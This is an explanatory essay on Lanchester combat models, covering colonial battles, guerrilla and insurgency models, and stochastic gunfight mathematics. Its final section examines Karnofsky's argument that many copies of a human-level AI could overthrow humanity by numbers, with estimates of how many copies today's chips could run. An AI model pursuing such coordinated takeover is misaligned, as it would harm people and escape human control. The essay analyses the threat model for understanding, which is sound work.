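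Kitchener also had advantages that no attrition equation includes. He built a railway as he advanced, which carried his supplies and gunboats in sections. The Khalifa did not defend the gorge at Shabluka, on Kitchener's route up the Nile, although Churchill thought a few hundred riflemen and a few guns could have blocked the river there. Nearly 6,000 Mahdists deserted in the two nights before the battle. Those who stayed attacked with great courage, and one of Kitchener's Egyptian battalions began to give way until a general moved two companies with fixed bayonets up behind it.

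The Khalifa could also have made Kitchener fight in Omdurman itself. Kitchener and his generals were happy to fight any number of Mahdists on the plain, but they wanted to reach the city before the enemy could get back into it. Among houses and narrow streets, a rifle that can kill at 2,000 yards has little advantage over one that can kill only at 50.

### Isandlwana

The writer Hilaire Belloc summed up colonial warfare in a couplet: "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not." Bellany's *Fighting Asymmetric Wars* opens with the couplet and applies the square law to modern wars between strong and weak forces, comparing them to colonial wars. But the better-armed side did not always win in colonial warfare. At Isandlwana, in southern Africa, on 22 January 1879, between 10,000 and 15,000 Zulus, most of them with spears, overran a British camp of about 1,800 men and killed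 more than 1,300. The British regulars had the same type of single-shot rifle that the Sudanese battalions carried at Omdurman.

The Zulus outnumbered the defenders by between 5 and 8 to 1, much longer odds than at Omdurman. To win, the defenders would have had to be 30 to 67 times as effective as the Zulus under the square law, or 5 to 8 times as effective under the linear law. The Zulus lost at most about 5,000 killed and wounded, or fewer than four for each defender killed.

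Long odds do not fully explain the defeat. Two months later, at Kambula, about 20,000 Zulus attacked some 2,300 British and allied troops, odds of nearly 9 to 1, and lost. The British force had only 83 killed or wounded. It had more artillery than the force at Isandlwana but much the same rifles, and it fought from behind wagons and earthworks, which kept most of the Zulus at a distance. At Isandlwana the British had not fortified the camp, and their firing line was too thin and too far forward to stop the Zulus from getting around it. Once the Zulus were among the tents, the British lost the advantage of their rifles' range, and the larger Zulu force could overwhelm them.

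## Guerrilla ambush: when only one side can see the other

At Omdurman, most of the Mahdists never got a chance to fight because Kitchener's weapons had a much longer range. Guerrillas with ordinary rifles can gain a similar advantage by hiding. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) works out how many soldiers it takes to overcome this advantage.

Let the soldiers, or regulars, be Red and the guerrillas Green. The regulars are in the open, so the guerrillas use aimed fire. The regulars know only roughly where the shots come from and answer with area fire:

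dR/dt = -gG

dG/dt = -rRG

The regulars' losses follow the square law and the guerrillas' follow the linear law, so this is the mixed law. Here g is the number of regulars that each guerrilla hits per hour, and r is the number of guerrillas that each regular hits per hour for every guerrilla in the zone. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels G on the right:

dG/dR = rR / g

so g dG = rR dR, and integration gives

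rR²/2 - gG = constant

The regulars win if rR²/2 is greater than gG at the start, that is, if

R > √(2gG/r)

The regulars' fighting strength grows with the square of their numbers, while the guerrillas' strength grows only in proportion to theirs. Extra regulars fire more shots and shorten the fight, which reduces their own losses. Extra guerrillas also fire more shots, but they make the regulars' shots more likely to hit someone.

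Suppose that g is 0.1, so each guerrilla hits a regular every ten hours on average, and that r is 0.0001.

| Guerrillas | Effectiveness of a guerrilla relative to a regular at the start | Regulars needed to win | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 times | more than 141 | 14 to 1 |
| 50 | 20 times | more than 316 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 200 | 5 times | more than 632 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2,000 | half | more than 2,000 | 1 to 1 |

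Beating a band four times as large takes only twice as many regulars. The second column shows why small bands are the strongest for their size. A guerrilla hits 0.1 regulars an hour in every row, but a regular firing into the zone hits 0.005 guerrillas an hour when it holds 50 of them and 0.02 when it holds 200. Above 2,000 guerrillas, the zone is so crowded that the guerrillas need the larger force to win.

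Strictly, the advantage depends on how thinly a band is spread rather than how small it is. If 200 guerrillas spread over four times the area that 50 would occupy, r falls to a quarter, and the regulars need to outnumber them 6.3 to 1, just as they would against the 50.

Even when the regulars win, the fight is long and they lose many men. If 400 of them fight 50 guerrillas to the finish, they lose about 155. Near the end, the 245 survivors need about 28 hours to halve the remaining band, because so few guerrillas are left to hit.

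### Many places to guard

Under the mixed law, splitting up weakens the regulars, whose strength depends on the square of their numbers, but not the guerrillas. Four guerrilla bands of 50 that attack the same regulars one after another wear them down exactly as much as one band of 200. A force of 640 regulars can beat 200 guerrillas, but if it sends out four patrols of 160, each patrol loses to a band of 50.

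Governments often have to divide their forces to protect many places. If 200 guerrillas can gather unnoticed against any one of four towns, and help can't arrive in time, each town needs its own garrison of 633. That makes about 2,530 regulars, or nearly 13 for each guerrilla, although 3.2 to 1 would be enough in any single fight. With ten towns, the government needs 32 regulars for each guerrilla.

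This may help explain why, according to Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, regulars had greatly outnumbered guerrillas overall in the recent wars that the defence had won. Deitchman thought that these high ratios would be extremely difficult to reduce, but that regulars could still win individual engagements by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes. The model cannot give the ratio required for a whole war because that depends on how many places need guarding and how fast reinforcements can travel.

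Terrain can produce a different kind of ambush. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, describes a column in a narrow pass where every defender can fire but only the leading attacker can fire back:

dR/dt = -gG

dG/dt = -r

The column then needs more than gG²/2r men. If shooters on both sides are equally effective, 20 ambushers can hold off a column of 200. The ambushers' numbers are squared in this case, so they should bring as many men as the position can hold.

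### When the regulars learn where to shoot

Soldiers in an ambush do not go on firing blindly for hours. They take cover, work out where the shots are coming from and start to aim. Schaffer (1967), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, added this to Deitchman's model in a study for the US Defense Department's research agency. In its simplest form, his equation for the guerrillas' losses is

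dG/dt = -R × [r₁G e^(-ct) + r₂(1 - e^(-ct))]

At the start, only the first term in the bracket, area fire, counts. The second term, aimed fire, gradually replaces it, so the battle moves from the mixed law to the square law. The constant c sets how quickly this happens. In Schaffer's model, the regulars also reach most of their eventual cover within half a minute, and extra terms account for soldiers who desert or surrender as casualties mount or when the enemy outnumbers them.

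He then had a computer solve the equations for 50 ambushers, assuming that both sides would eventually shoot equally well. Against 100 regulars who never desert, the ambushers lose if the regulars reach 40% of the ambushers' effectiveness within 15 minutes, or 20% within five. If one regular deserts or surrenders for every two casualties, the regulars typically have to reach 40% within five minutes. Even with perfect discipline, 75 regulars have to reach 40% within five minutes, and 50 regulars never win.

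If the ambushers keep good discipline, the regulars' poor shooting at first makes little difference to the outcome. Schaffer varied their initial disadvantage from 50 to 1 up to 5,000 to 1, and this mattered much less than how quickly they recovered. He concluded that ambushers without supporting weapons usually beat forces 50% larger than their own and often beat forces twice as large. They can also do well in a fight they would eventually lose, if they leave before the larger force can use its numbers.

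Weapons that respond quickly did not do enough to save the regulars. Schaffer thought this was partly because their designers had tried to kill ambushers rather than stop them from shooting, and he suggested replacing fragmentation grenades with tear gas. His suggestion follows from the model, since the regulars' main problem is surviving the first few minutes.

His equations for open skirmishes show how much area fire depends on crowding. He gave 50 men a howitzer battery against 75 men without one. The guns changed the winner in only one of the cases he tried when the 75 stood about 80 feet apart, but in every case when they stood about 25 feet apart. If the guns opened fire five minutes late, six of those ten reversals disappeared.

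All these figures come from values that Schaffer chose as illustrations, not from records of ambushes. He warned that the models could not adequately predict how an insurgency would end.

### What information is worth

Between seeing every guerrilla and seeing none there are intermediate cases, which Kress covers with a single number, μ, for the quality of the regulars' information. With G₀ for the guerrillas' number at the start, their losses are

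dG/dt = -rR × [μ + (1 - μ)G/G₀]

Here r is a rate per regular, as under the square law. The square law applies if μ is 1, meaning the regulars can see everyone, and the mixed law applies if μ is 0, meaning they are firing blindly. The table shows what the regulars need to be an even match for the guerrillas, compared with what they would need if both sides could see.

| Information, μ | Extra effectiveness needed | Or extra regulars needed |
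|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 4% |
| 1 | none | none |

Kress concludes that a small increase in effectiveness is generally worth more than the same proportional increase in information. This conclusion depends on how he wrote the equation. At the start, G equals G₀, so the bracket is 1 for any value of μ. Hidden guerrillas are therefore as easy to hit at first as visible ones, and hiding helps them only as their numbers fall.

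In the example with 50 guerrillas, hiding was worth much more than a twofold difference in shooting effectiveness. If the regulars could see the guerrillas and shoot as effectively as them, they would need just over 50 men to win, compared with 316 when firing blindly. To win with that few while still firing blindly, their fire would have to be 40 times as effective. If they could aim even a tenth of their fire, they would hit guerrillas almost three times as fast at the start.

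### Is the battle worth fighting?

A government may be able to win a battle and still have good reason not to fight it. Kaplan and colleagues, whose work Kress reviews, suppose that guerrillas will kill k civilians if the government leaves them alone, and that the government counts a soldier's death the same as a civilian's. If T is the number of regulars needed for an even fight and k is less than T, attacking reduces total deaths only if the government sends more than

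k/2 + T²/2k

regulars. Against the 50 guerrillas, T is 316. If they would kill 200 civilians, the government needs more than 350 regulars. It could win with 320, but it would lose about 270 soldiers to save 200 civilians.

For the same reason, a government should sometimes attack fewer places than it could capture. Suppose there are eight distant strongholds, each with 50 guerrillas who would together kill 400 civilians, and the government has 2,530 regulars. If it attacks all eight, it barely wins, saving 3,200 civilians but losing about 2,500 soldiers. If it attacks only six, it saves 2,400 civilians and loses about 860 soldiers.

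### Bystanders and recruits

Blind fire does more than miss guerrillas. When they live among civilians, it hits bystanders, and some of the bystanders' relatives and neighbours may then join the guerrillas. Kress and Roberto Szechtman modelled this in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009). With P for the population, a for the rate at which the government sends reinforcements and θ for the number of recruits per bystander hit, the simplest version of their model is

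dR/dt = a - gG

dG/dt = -rR × [μ + (1 - μ)G/P] + θrR(1 - μ)(1 - G/P)

The first term of the second equation covers blows that hit insurgents, through good information or luck. The second term covers blows that hit bystanders and produce recruits.

Both terms contain R, so the number of soldiers has no effect on whether the insurgency grows or shrinks. A larger army kills insurgents faster and creates new ones faster in the same proportion. When insurgents are a tiny part of the population, the insurgency grows if

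μ < θ / (1 + θ)

Suppose the insurgency gains one recruit for every two bystanders hit, so θ is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. If the government has good information for 20 of every 100 blows, those 20 hit insurgents. Nearly all of the other 80 hit bystanders, which produces about 40 recruits, so the insurgency gains about 20 members. If the government has good information for 40 blows, it hits 40 insurgents and creates about 30 new ones.

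An insurgency that grows in this way eventually stops growing, because random blows hit more insurgents as their share of the population rises. In the first case, it levels off at one sixth of the population. The government survives if it can replace the soldiers that this many insurgents kill, and collapses if it can't. However large its army is at the start, the government cannot eliminate the insurgency. In the second case, the insurgency always shrinks, but it can still win if it starts out large enough to destroy the army first.

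In a fuller version, the government's information gets worse as the insurgency shrinks, because a smaller group is harder to find. The government then starts hitting bystanders again just when it is close to winning, so it can at most keep the insurgency small. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a press release from the professional society that published the study, stresses this result.

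The result is only as reliable as the assumption about information. A nearly defeated group might instead become easier to find if its members start to surrender and inform on one another. Deitchman also counted some governments as successful, though some of their victories may have been what Kress calls containment.

Kress mentions one way the government can win. If it sends reinforcements at least as fast as the insurgents kill soldiers, its army keeps growing and destroys the insurgency, but civilians suffer enormously. This can work only if insurgent recruitment stops keeping pace with the number of bystanders hit. Otherwise, the size of the army makes no difference.

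### When armed revolts succeed

Some revolts are open struggles for territory. Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *When do armed revolts succeed*, divide a country into people who support the rebels, a share s of the population, and people who support the regime. Let x be the share who support the rebels and live under rebel control, and y the share who support the regime and live under the regime's control. Each side draws its strength from supporters in its own territory:

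dx/dt = f₁x(s - x) - h₁xy

dy/dt = f₂y(1 - s - y) - h₂xy

The f terms describe a side freeing its own supporters, and the h terms describe the other side capturing them. Losses depend on the product of the sizes of two groups, as in the linear law for area fire.

To see who wins, suppose that the rebels hold almost the whole country and the regime's supporters start a small uprising. The uprising grows at a rate of f₂(1 - s), and the rebels suppress it at a rate of h₂s. They can therefore hold the whole country only if

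f₂/h₂ < s/(1 - s)

By the same reasoning, the regime wins only if f₁/h₁ is less than (1 - s)/s. If neither condition holds, the result is a stalemate. The outcome depends on popular support and how well each side fights, particularly in hostile areas. The initial sizes of the two sides do not affect it, as long as both start with some friendly territory.

A side that is good only at defending friendly areas can avoid defeat but cannot win. Likewise, foreign air strikes in areas that support the rebels can save them from defeat, but the rebels need help in the regime's areas to win.

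This changes if people switch to whichever side seems to be winning. Each success then brings more supporters, stalemates are no longer stable, and initial numbers matter again because the side that starts with an advantage may keep it.

Atkinson and colleagues applied the model to three conflicts in September 2011:

- In Libya, they estimated the rebels' support at 40%. The regime should then have won alone, since it was beating the rebels even in their own areas. NATO's early air strikes were mostly defensive and produced a stalemate, and its later support for rebel attacks preceded the fall of Tripoli.
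- In Afghanistan, they assumed that the Taliban had the support of 54% of the population. The stalemate would continue unless the government's ratio f/h in its own areas fell below 1.17, which would give the Taliban victory, or the Taliban's fell below 0.85, which would give the government victory.
- In Syria, the government could count on 10% to 25% of the population. In an armed revolt, it would need a ratio of at least 9 with the lower figure and 3 with the higher one. They thought it unlikely that the government could keep this up.

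The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, after more than 13 years of conflict. The model is compatible with both outcomes, but also with the long stalemates before them. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that no data set contained the information needed to estimate the ratios. For Libya, they inferred the ratios from which side was winning, so the model's agreement with events there is not an independent test.

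Syria's war also had more than two sides. Kress found that when three or more sides use aimed fire and can shift it at any time, either one side can beat all the others combined or all of them fight on until nobody is left. If everyone is equally effective, the strongest side must outnumber the rest combined to win, so with forces of 100, 60 and 50, nobody wins. Kress applied this to Syria and wrote that only a dominant player, such as Russia, could end the war with a victory. The model leaves out negotiation, changes of allegiance and armies that stop fighting.

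### Little evidence either way

Researchers have developed these models much further than they have tested them. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) lists a few comparisons of Lanchester models with real wars, including one by Schaffer on Vietnam and one by Kress and colleagues on Syria. Fain tentatively found that attacks on fortified positions in Italy followed the mixed law, but those were battles between regular armies. More recent work, such as *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025), still concentrates on the mathematics of how harm to civilians affects an insurgency.

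For a long time, there was also little evidence on force ratios in insurgencies. During the Iraq war, many people accepted James Quinlivan's argument that success depends on force density, but the Dupuy Institute points out that he had only 13 cases. Larger datasets existed but lacked detailed figures for each side's strength, which the US government later paid researchers to collect.

Deitchman's model does make one prediction that nobody needs to count hidden guerrillas to test. Dividing the regulars' losses by the guerrillas' gives

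g / rR

which does not contain G. In ambushes on similar ground, a patrol of 100 should therefore lose about half as many men per guerrilla killed as a patrol of 50, however many guerrillas are waiting. Under the linear law, the size of the patrol should make no difference.

The test requires reliable counts of dead guerrillas, which are hard to get when survivors carry off the bodies and both sides use casualty figures as propaganda. Schaffer hoped his equations could help show which casualty claims were credible, but using them that way would mean checking the data against a model that the data had never confirmed.

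## The OK Corral: chance and the survival of small forces

If three fighters meet two equally good ones under the square law, the basic equations predict that the three always win, with √(3² - 2²), or about 2.2, of them left. With so few fighters, a lucky shot or two can change the result, and the smaller side should win more than a fifth of the time. The equations are also unreliable when large forces are closely matched. For an exactly even fight, they predict that both sides shrink together until nobody is left, although whoever fires the last successful shot must still be alive.

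### One loss at a time

A stochastic model replaces the smooth decline with a series of single losses and lets chance decide which side suffers each one. Under the square law, each side's risk is proportional to the enemy's strength at that moment. With R Reds and G Greens still fighting, the probabilities are

next loss is Green: rR / (rR + gG)

next loss is Red: gG / (rR + gG)

Under the linear law, the probabilities are r/(r + g) and g/(r + g), however many are left. *Theory of Combat* (Brown, 1963) gives exact solutions for both versions.

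Two Reds fight one equally good Green. Under the square law, the Green is the first loss with probability 2/3, which ends the fight. A Red is the first loss with probability 1/3, which leaves an even duel, so the Green wins with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Under the linear law, either side is equally likely to suffer the first loss, so the Green wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Against n opponents, the lone fighter has to win n times in a row. Under the square law the probability is

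1/(n + 1) × 1/n × ... × 1/2 = 1/(n + 1)!

a formula that appears in Hankin (2024), in *Discrete Lanchester Attrition Models*. Under the linear law it is 1/2 multiplied by itself n times. Against five opponents, that makes 1 in 720 under the square law and 1 in 32 under the linear law.

Better fighters gain from chance too. Under the ordinary square law, a lone fighter who is five times as effective as each of three enemies always loses. In the stochastic model, he wins with probability 5/8 × 5/7 × 5/6, or 37%. If he is nine times as effective, the two sides are equal under the ordinary law, and his probability of winning in the stochastic model is 55%.

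For larger groups, Brown's method works backwards from the end of the fight. Let P(R, G) be Red's chance of winning and A the probability that the next loss is Green. Then

P(R, G) = A × P(R, G - 1) + (1 - A) × P(R - 1, G)

For three against two, A is 3/5. If a Green falls, three Reds face one Green and win with probability 23/24. If a Red falls, the fight is even. The three therefore win with probability 3/5 × 23/24 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 77.5%. A computer can fill in a table this way. In Hankin's table, one extra fighter helps less as the groups grow. The larger side wins 83% of the time at 2 against 1, but only 66% at 9 against 8.

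### How an advantage hardens

If the ratio stays at 2 to 1 instead, the smaller side's chances fall sharply as both forces grow. The table gives its probability of winning when all the fighters are equally good.

| Larger side against smaller | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 against 2 | 8% | 19% | 33% |
| 10 against 5 | 1.2% | 9% | 33% |
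| 20 against 10 | 0.07% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 100 against 50 | less than one in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

A small force needs a run of luck to overcome its disadvantage, and a longer run in a bigger fight. When both forces grow in proportion, the gap between them grows at the same rate, but the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of their size. Under the square law, each casualty is also more likely to come from the smaller side. When 20 fight 10, the first casualty is twice as likely to come from the 10, and their odds worsen with each loss.

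Under the logarithmic law, the larger side's chance of winning does not approach certainty as both forces grow in proportion. Each side's chance of suffering the next loss is proportional to its own numbers, so the fight is like drawing red and green balls from an urn without putting them back. The side whose colour is drawn last wins. If one ball in three is green, the last ball is green one time in three, however many balls the urn holds. *On Sampling Without Replacement and OK-Corral Urn Models* (Kuba, 2010) analyses this urn problem together with the gunfight.

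Luck in individual shots cannot explain why large armies lose to small ones. In Helmbold and Khan's collection of battles, attackers with more than three times the defender's numbers still lost about a quarter of the time. Under the stochastic square and linear laws, such defeats would be practically impossible with thousands of equally good men on each side. The defenders must have been more effective, or willing to bear heavier losses, or lucky in a way that affected a whole army at once, as with fog or a misunderstood order. Luck of that sort does not average out over thousands of men as the luck of single shots does. Liang and Zhong's random version of the square law represents it better.

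### A formula for larger forces

The exact formulas add and subtract very large numbers, which makes them awkward for big battles. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) gives a simpler approximation, based on a method that separates the two sides.

A fictitious process gives the order of losses the same probabilities as the real fight. In this process, Red and Green lose units independently, and the side that runs out first loses. While Red has k units left, the wait until its next loss is random and averages rk. For Green, the average is gk. A side with more firepower therefore takes longer, on average, to lose its next unit. The waits are also memoryless, meaning that however long one has lasted, the time remaining has the same distribution. The probability that Green's next loss comes before Red's is then rR/(rR + gG), exactly as in the real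 fight.

Red's clock lasts on average r(1 + 2 + ... + R), or about rR²/2. This is half its fighting strength under the square law. The variance, which measures how far luck spreads the result, is about r²R³/3. Adding up many independent waits gives roughly a bell curve, so Red's chance of winning is about Φ(θ), where

θ = (rR²/2 - gG²/2) / √(r²R³/3 + g²G³/3)

The numerator is the average difference between the two clocks, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference. Φ(θ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below θ, which is 50% when θ is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

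Kearney and Martin tested this formula on a battle of 12 against 10 fighters with equal effectiveness. The numerator is 72 - 50 = 22 and the denominator is √(576 + 333.3) = 30.2, so θ is 0.73 and the larger side should win with probability 0.77, compared with an exact value of 0.768. The formula is a little less accurate when 12 fighters meet 8 who are twice as effective. It gives the 12 a 0.59 probability of winning, while the exact value is 0.575.

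The approximation is much less reliable for rare upsets. It gives 10 fighters a 0.3% chance of beating 20, more than four times the exact 0.07%. The exact recurrence is easy to compute for forces this small, so it is the better way to find the odds of such an upset.

In the same model, a side of ten draws level with an equally effective side of twelve in about 46% of fights. This is twice as often as it wins, because it can't win without first drawing level, and from there each side wins half the time. At 20 against 10, the smaller side draws level in about one fight in 700.

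When the fighters are equally good and the numbers fairly close, the formula for θ reduces to

θ = √3 × (R - G) / √(R + G)

In *Martingales in the OK Corral*, Kingman (1999) proved that this becomes exact as the forces grow. He pointed out that a side wins with probability above 0.9997 if its lead is more than twice the square root of the total number of fighters. For 100 fighters, that lead is 20, or 60 against 40. For 10,000, it is 200, or 5,100 against 4,900, so an advantage of only 4% is close to decisive.

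Under the linear law the √3 disappears, and the same leads win about 98% of the time. In a series of even duels, every loss changes the lead by one, so late luck matters as much as early luck. Under the square law, the difference of the squares decides the outcome, and each loss changes it by about the number of fighters still alive. Late losses therefore change it very little, and the total variance is only a third of what it would be if every loss counted as much as the first.

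### The survivors of an even fight

Mathematicians know this model as the OK Corral, after the gunfight in Tombstone, Arizona, in 1881. The name comes from Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, who imagined two lines of hopeless shots firing at each other until one line is gone. They asked how many would be left if the lines started equal, and found that the average grows as the 3/4 power of their size. For N gunmen on each side it is about

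1.05 × N^(3/4)

With 100 on each side, N^(3/4) is 31.6, so about 33 survive.

The power comes from the difference of squares, R² - G². When a Green falls it rises by 2G - 1, and when a Red falls it drops by 2R - 1. While the sides are nearly equal, both amounts are close to R + G, the total still alive, and both are about equally likely. The difference therefore wanders up and down in steps that shrink from 2N to almost nothing. The variances of the steps add up to

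(2N)² + (2N - 1)² + ... + 1², or about (2N)³/3

so the typical size of the difference at the end is the square root of this, which grows as N^(3/2). But at the end one side has nobody and the other has S survivors, so the difference is S² in one direction or the other. If S² grows as N^(3/2), S grows as N^(3/4).

For 100 against 100, (2N)³/3 is about 2.67 million. Its square root is 1,633, and the square root of that is 40. The average number of survivors is a little lower, at 33, because the difference of squares is often smaller than its typical size.

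| Fighters on each side | Average survivors, square law | Share of one side | Average survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 33% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1,050 | 11% | 113 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,200 | 3.3% | 1,130 |

The basic equations predict no survivors. In a huge battle, this is close to the true fraction that survives but far below the true number. More survive under the square law than under the linear law because a side that gets ahead by luck then tends to get further ahead. Under the linear law an early lead does not reinforce itself, and the number of survivors grows only as the square root of N.

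Turner (2004), in *Convergence of Markov Processes Near Saddle Fixed Points*, treats the gunfight as the simplest example of a system that stays random even in the limit of large numbers. Under the basic equations, two evenly matched sides shrink towards zero together, but this balance is unstable. Any small difference between the sides grows exponentially as the total shrinks, so random differences too small to notice at the start eventually decide the winner.

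The square law closely predicts the average number of survivors once one side has a modest lead. Williams and McIlroy calculated that a fight between two forces of 8,192 leaves 904 survivors on average, where the basic equations predict none. With 8,320 against 8,064, the average is 2,024, and the basic equations predict 2,048.

Individual fights vary widely around these averages. Under Kingman's limiting distribution, about one fight in ten between two groups of 100 leaves 14 survivors or fewer, and another one in ten leaves 52 or more.

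### Who proved what

Simulations had suggested the 3/4 power, and Williams and McIlroy supported it with exact computer calculations and the argument about the difference of squares. That argument assumes that the sides stay nearly equal throughout, which is false near the end, so its accuracy astonished them. At 8,192 a side, it is off by about 0.3 of a survivor. Kingman gave the first proof of the 3/4 power the following year.

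Kingman and Volkov (2003), in *Solution to the OK Corral Model via Decoupling of Friedman's Urn*, derived the exact probability of each number of survivors in an even fight. A gunfight run backwards resembles a known urn problem, in which one draws a ball, puts it back and adds a ball of the other colour. They gave each colour its own independent clock so that the two could be treated separately, which is also the method behind the normal approximation. For 20 against 20, the probability of exactly five survivors is 5.4%. That figure was right, but their general formula contained a mistake, which they corrected in 2019.

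Several of these results had appeared earlier in other forms. Kearney and Martin say that Brown and D. G. Smith deserve credit for solving the gunfight in the 1960s, because the gunfight is the square law with two equally effective sides. Kuba and Panholzer (2011), in *On Death Processes and Urn Models*, say that Wolfgang Stadje had published limit results for more general versions in 1998, apparently unknown to the others. Kearney and Martin believed their exact formula for the chance of winning was new, but Kuba had published an equivalent one in 2010.

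### Giving up early

All these fights go on until one side is gone. Hankin asks what happens if a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind. Suppose that one fleet has n ships and the other n - 1, all equally good. The next loss falls on the smaller fleet with probability n/(2n - 1), and it surrenders. Otherwise the fleets are level, and each wins half the time. The larger fleet's chance of winning is therefore

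n/(2n - 1) + ½ × (n - 1)/(2n - 1) = (3n - 1)/(4n - 2)

(Hankin's notation mistakenly assigns this formula to the smaller fleet.) For 9 ships against 8, it gives the larger fleet a 76% chance of winning, compared with 66% in a fight to the finish, because the smaller fleet gives up fights that it would sometimes have gone on to win.

In return, far fewer ships sink. The 9 against 8 battle ends after an average of about 2.7 losses across both sides, instead of about 12. Under the rule, a fleet that starts two or more ships behind surrenders without firing a shot. At 20 against 10, it gives up only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of winning, but at 9 against 7 it gives up a chance of nearly one in five.

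When the fleets are large, a fleet that is one ship ahead has a chance of winning that tends towards 75%, since the next loss is almost equally likely to fall on either side. If each fleet instead fights on until it is three ships behind, the chance tends towards two thirds. The longer both sides are willing to fight, the less a one-ship lead improves the odds of winning, unless the fight lasts long enough for the lead to grow under the square law.

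A small force gains most when only its opponent is quick to give up. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) multiplies a side's square-law strength by 1 - β² if that side withdraws once its numbers fall to a fraction β of the original. If 20 fighters will leave after losing two (β = 0.9) and their 10 opponents will fight to the last, the strength of the 20 drops from 400 to 400 × 0.19 = 76. The 10 have a strength of 100, so they win.

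Chance makes this result less certain but does not reverse it. Under the stochastic square law, the 10 have a 72% chance of driving off the 20 if the 20 leave at their second loss, and a 22% chance if they stay until their fifth. In a fight to the finish, the chance was 0.07%, so the 10's prospects depend far more on how many losses the larger side will tolerate than on luck in the shooting.

Atkinson and colleagues describe such a withdrawal at Ein-A-Tinna, in Lebanon, in 1982. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks came round a sharp bend on a mountain road and met about six Syrian tanks. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire, while all the Syrians could. After the Syrians hit three tanks in turn, the Israeli commander pulled back to regroup. Assuming equally good tanks, the equations for a column in a narrow pass predict that he would have won if he had pressed on, losing about 18 of his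 30 tanks to destroy six.

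## The argument that AI copies could outnumber people

An army needs months to train each soldier, and an ant colony needs weeks to raise each worker. Training an AI model also takes months, but its developer can then run thousands or millions of copies at once. Some writers on AI risk have concluded that AI systems could defeat humanity by weight of numbers, even if no single system were more capable than a person.

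### What a copy costs

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and copying the file costs almost nothing. At half a byte per weight, a model with 10 trillion weights fills 5 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer that in about seven minutes.

Running the model takes hardware. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) gives the example of a model of this size on a specialised chip, expected in 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The weights take up 5 terabytes and other uses take up 1.8, which leaves 11. Each running copy needs about 25 gigabytes of that for a record of what it has read and written so far, so the chip can run 440 copies that share one set of weights.

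A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The developer could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and run only ten copies on each group of chips. That gives 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens per second. The slow copies produce about 15 times as many tokens in total, but a fast copy finishes a long job 30 times sooner. If tokens per second measured effectiveness in a fight, the slow copies together would be about 15 times as strong as the fast ones under the linear law and about 6,500 times as strong under the square law.

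### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could overthrow humanity if they worked together to do so.

His numbers rest on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that developers would build the first human-level system around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

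10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The computation used to train the system would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same hardware could run all 300 million at once. If training took three months, the hardware would have to be four times as powerful and could run more than a billion copies at once.

Three hundred million copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1, but there would be about 17 people of working age for every copy. To outnumber people, the copies would have to multiply further. Karnofsky expected them to earn money to rent more hardware, and to find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which could quickly bring their numbers into the billions.

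He compares populations and resources without using Lanchester's laws, so he doesn't show how much a numerical advantage is worth. If people outnumbered copies 17 to one, each copy would need to be nearly 300 times as effective as a person to match them under the square law, but only 17 times as effective under the linear law.

### How many copies could run today

Karnofsky's figure was a forecast for one developer's hardware in the 2030s, but all the AI hardware in the world could already match it in theory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, enough for nearly 20 copies at Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second each. At that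 rate, all the chips together could run about 317 million copies.

In practice, chips running models work well below their rated speed. At 5% to 30% of that speed, the number falls to between 16 and 95 million. The figure of 10^14 for what human-level thought requires is also a guess. Using 10^15, another common guess, would make all these numbers ten times smaller.

Counting the work that models do avoids guessing about the brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But models often need more tokens than people for the same job. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that took a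 person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could do at the time.

Other estimates count different things. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, assumes that a digital worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems by the roles they fill, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds.

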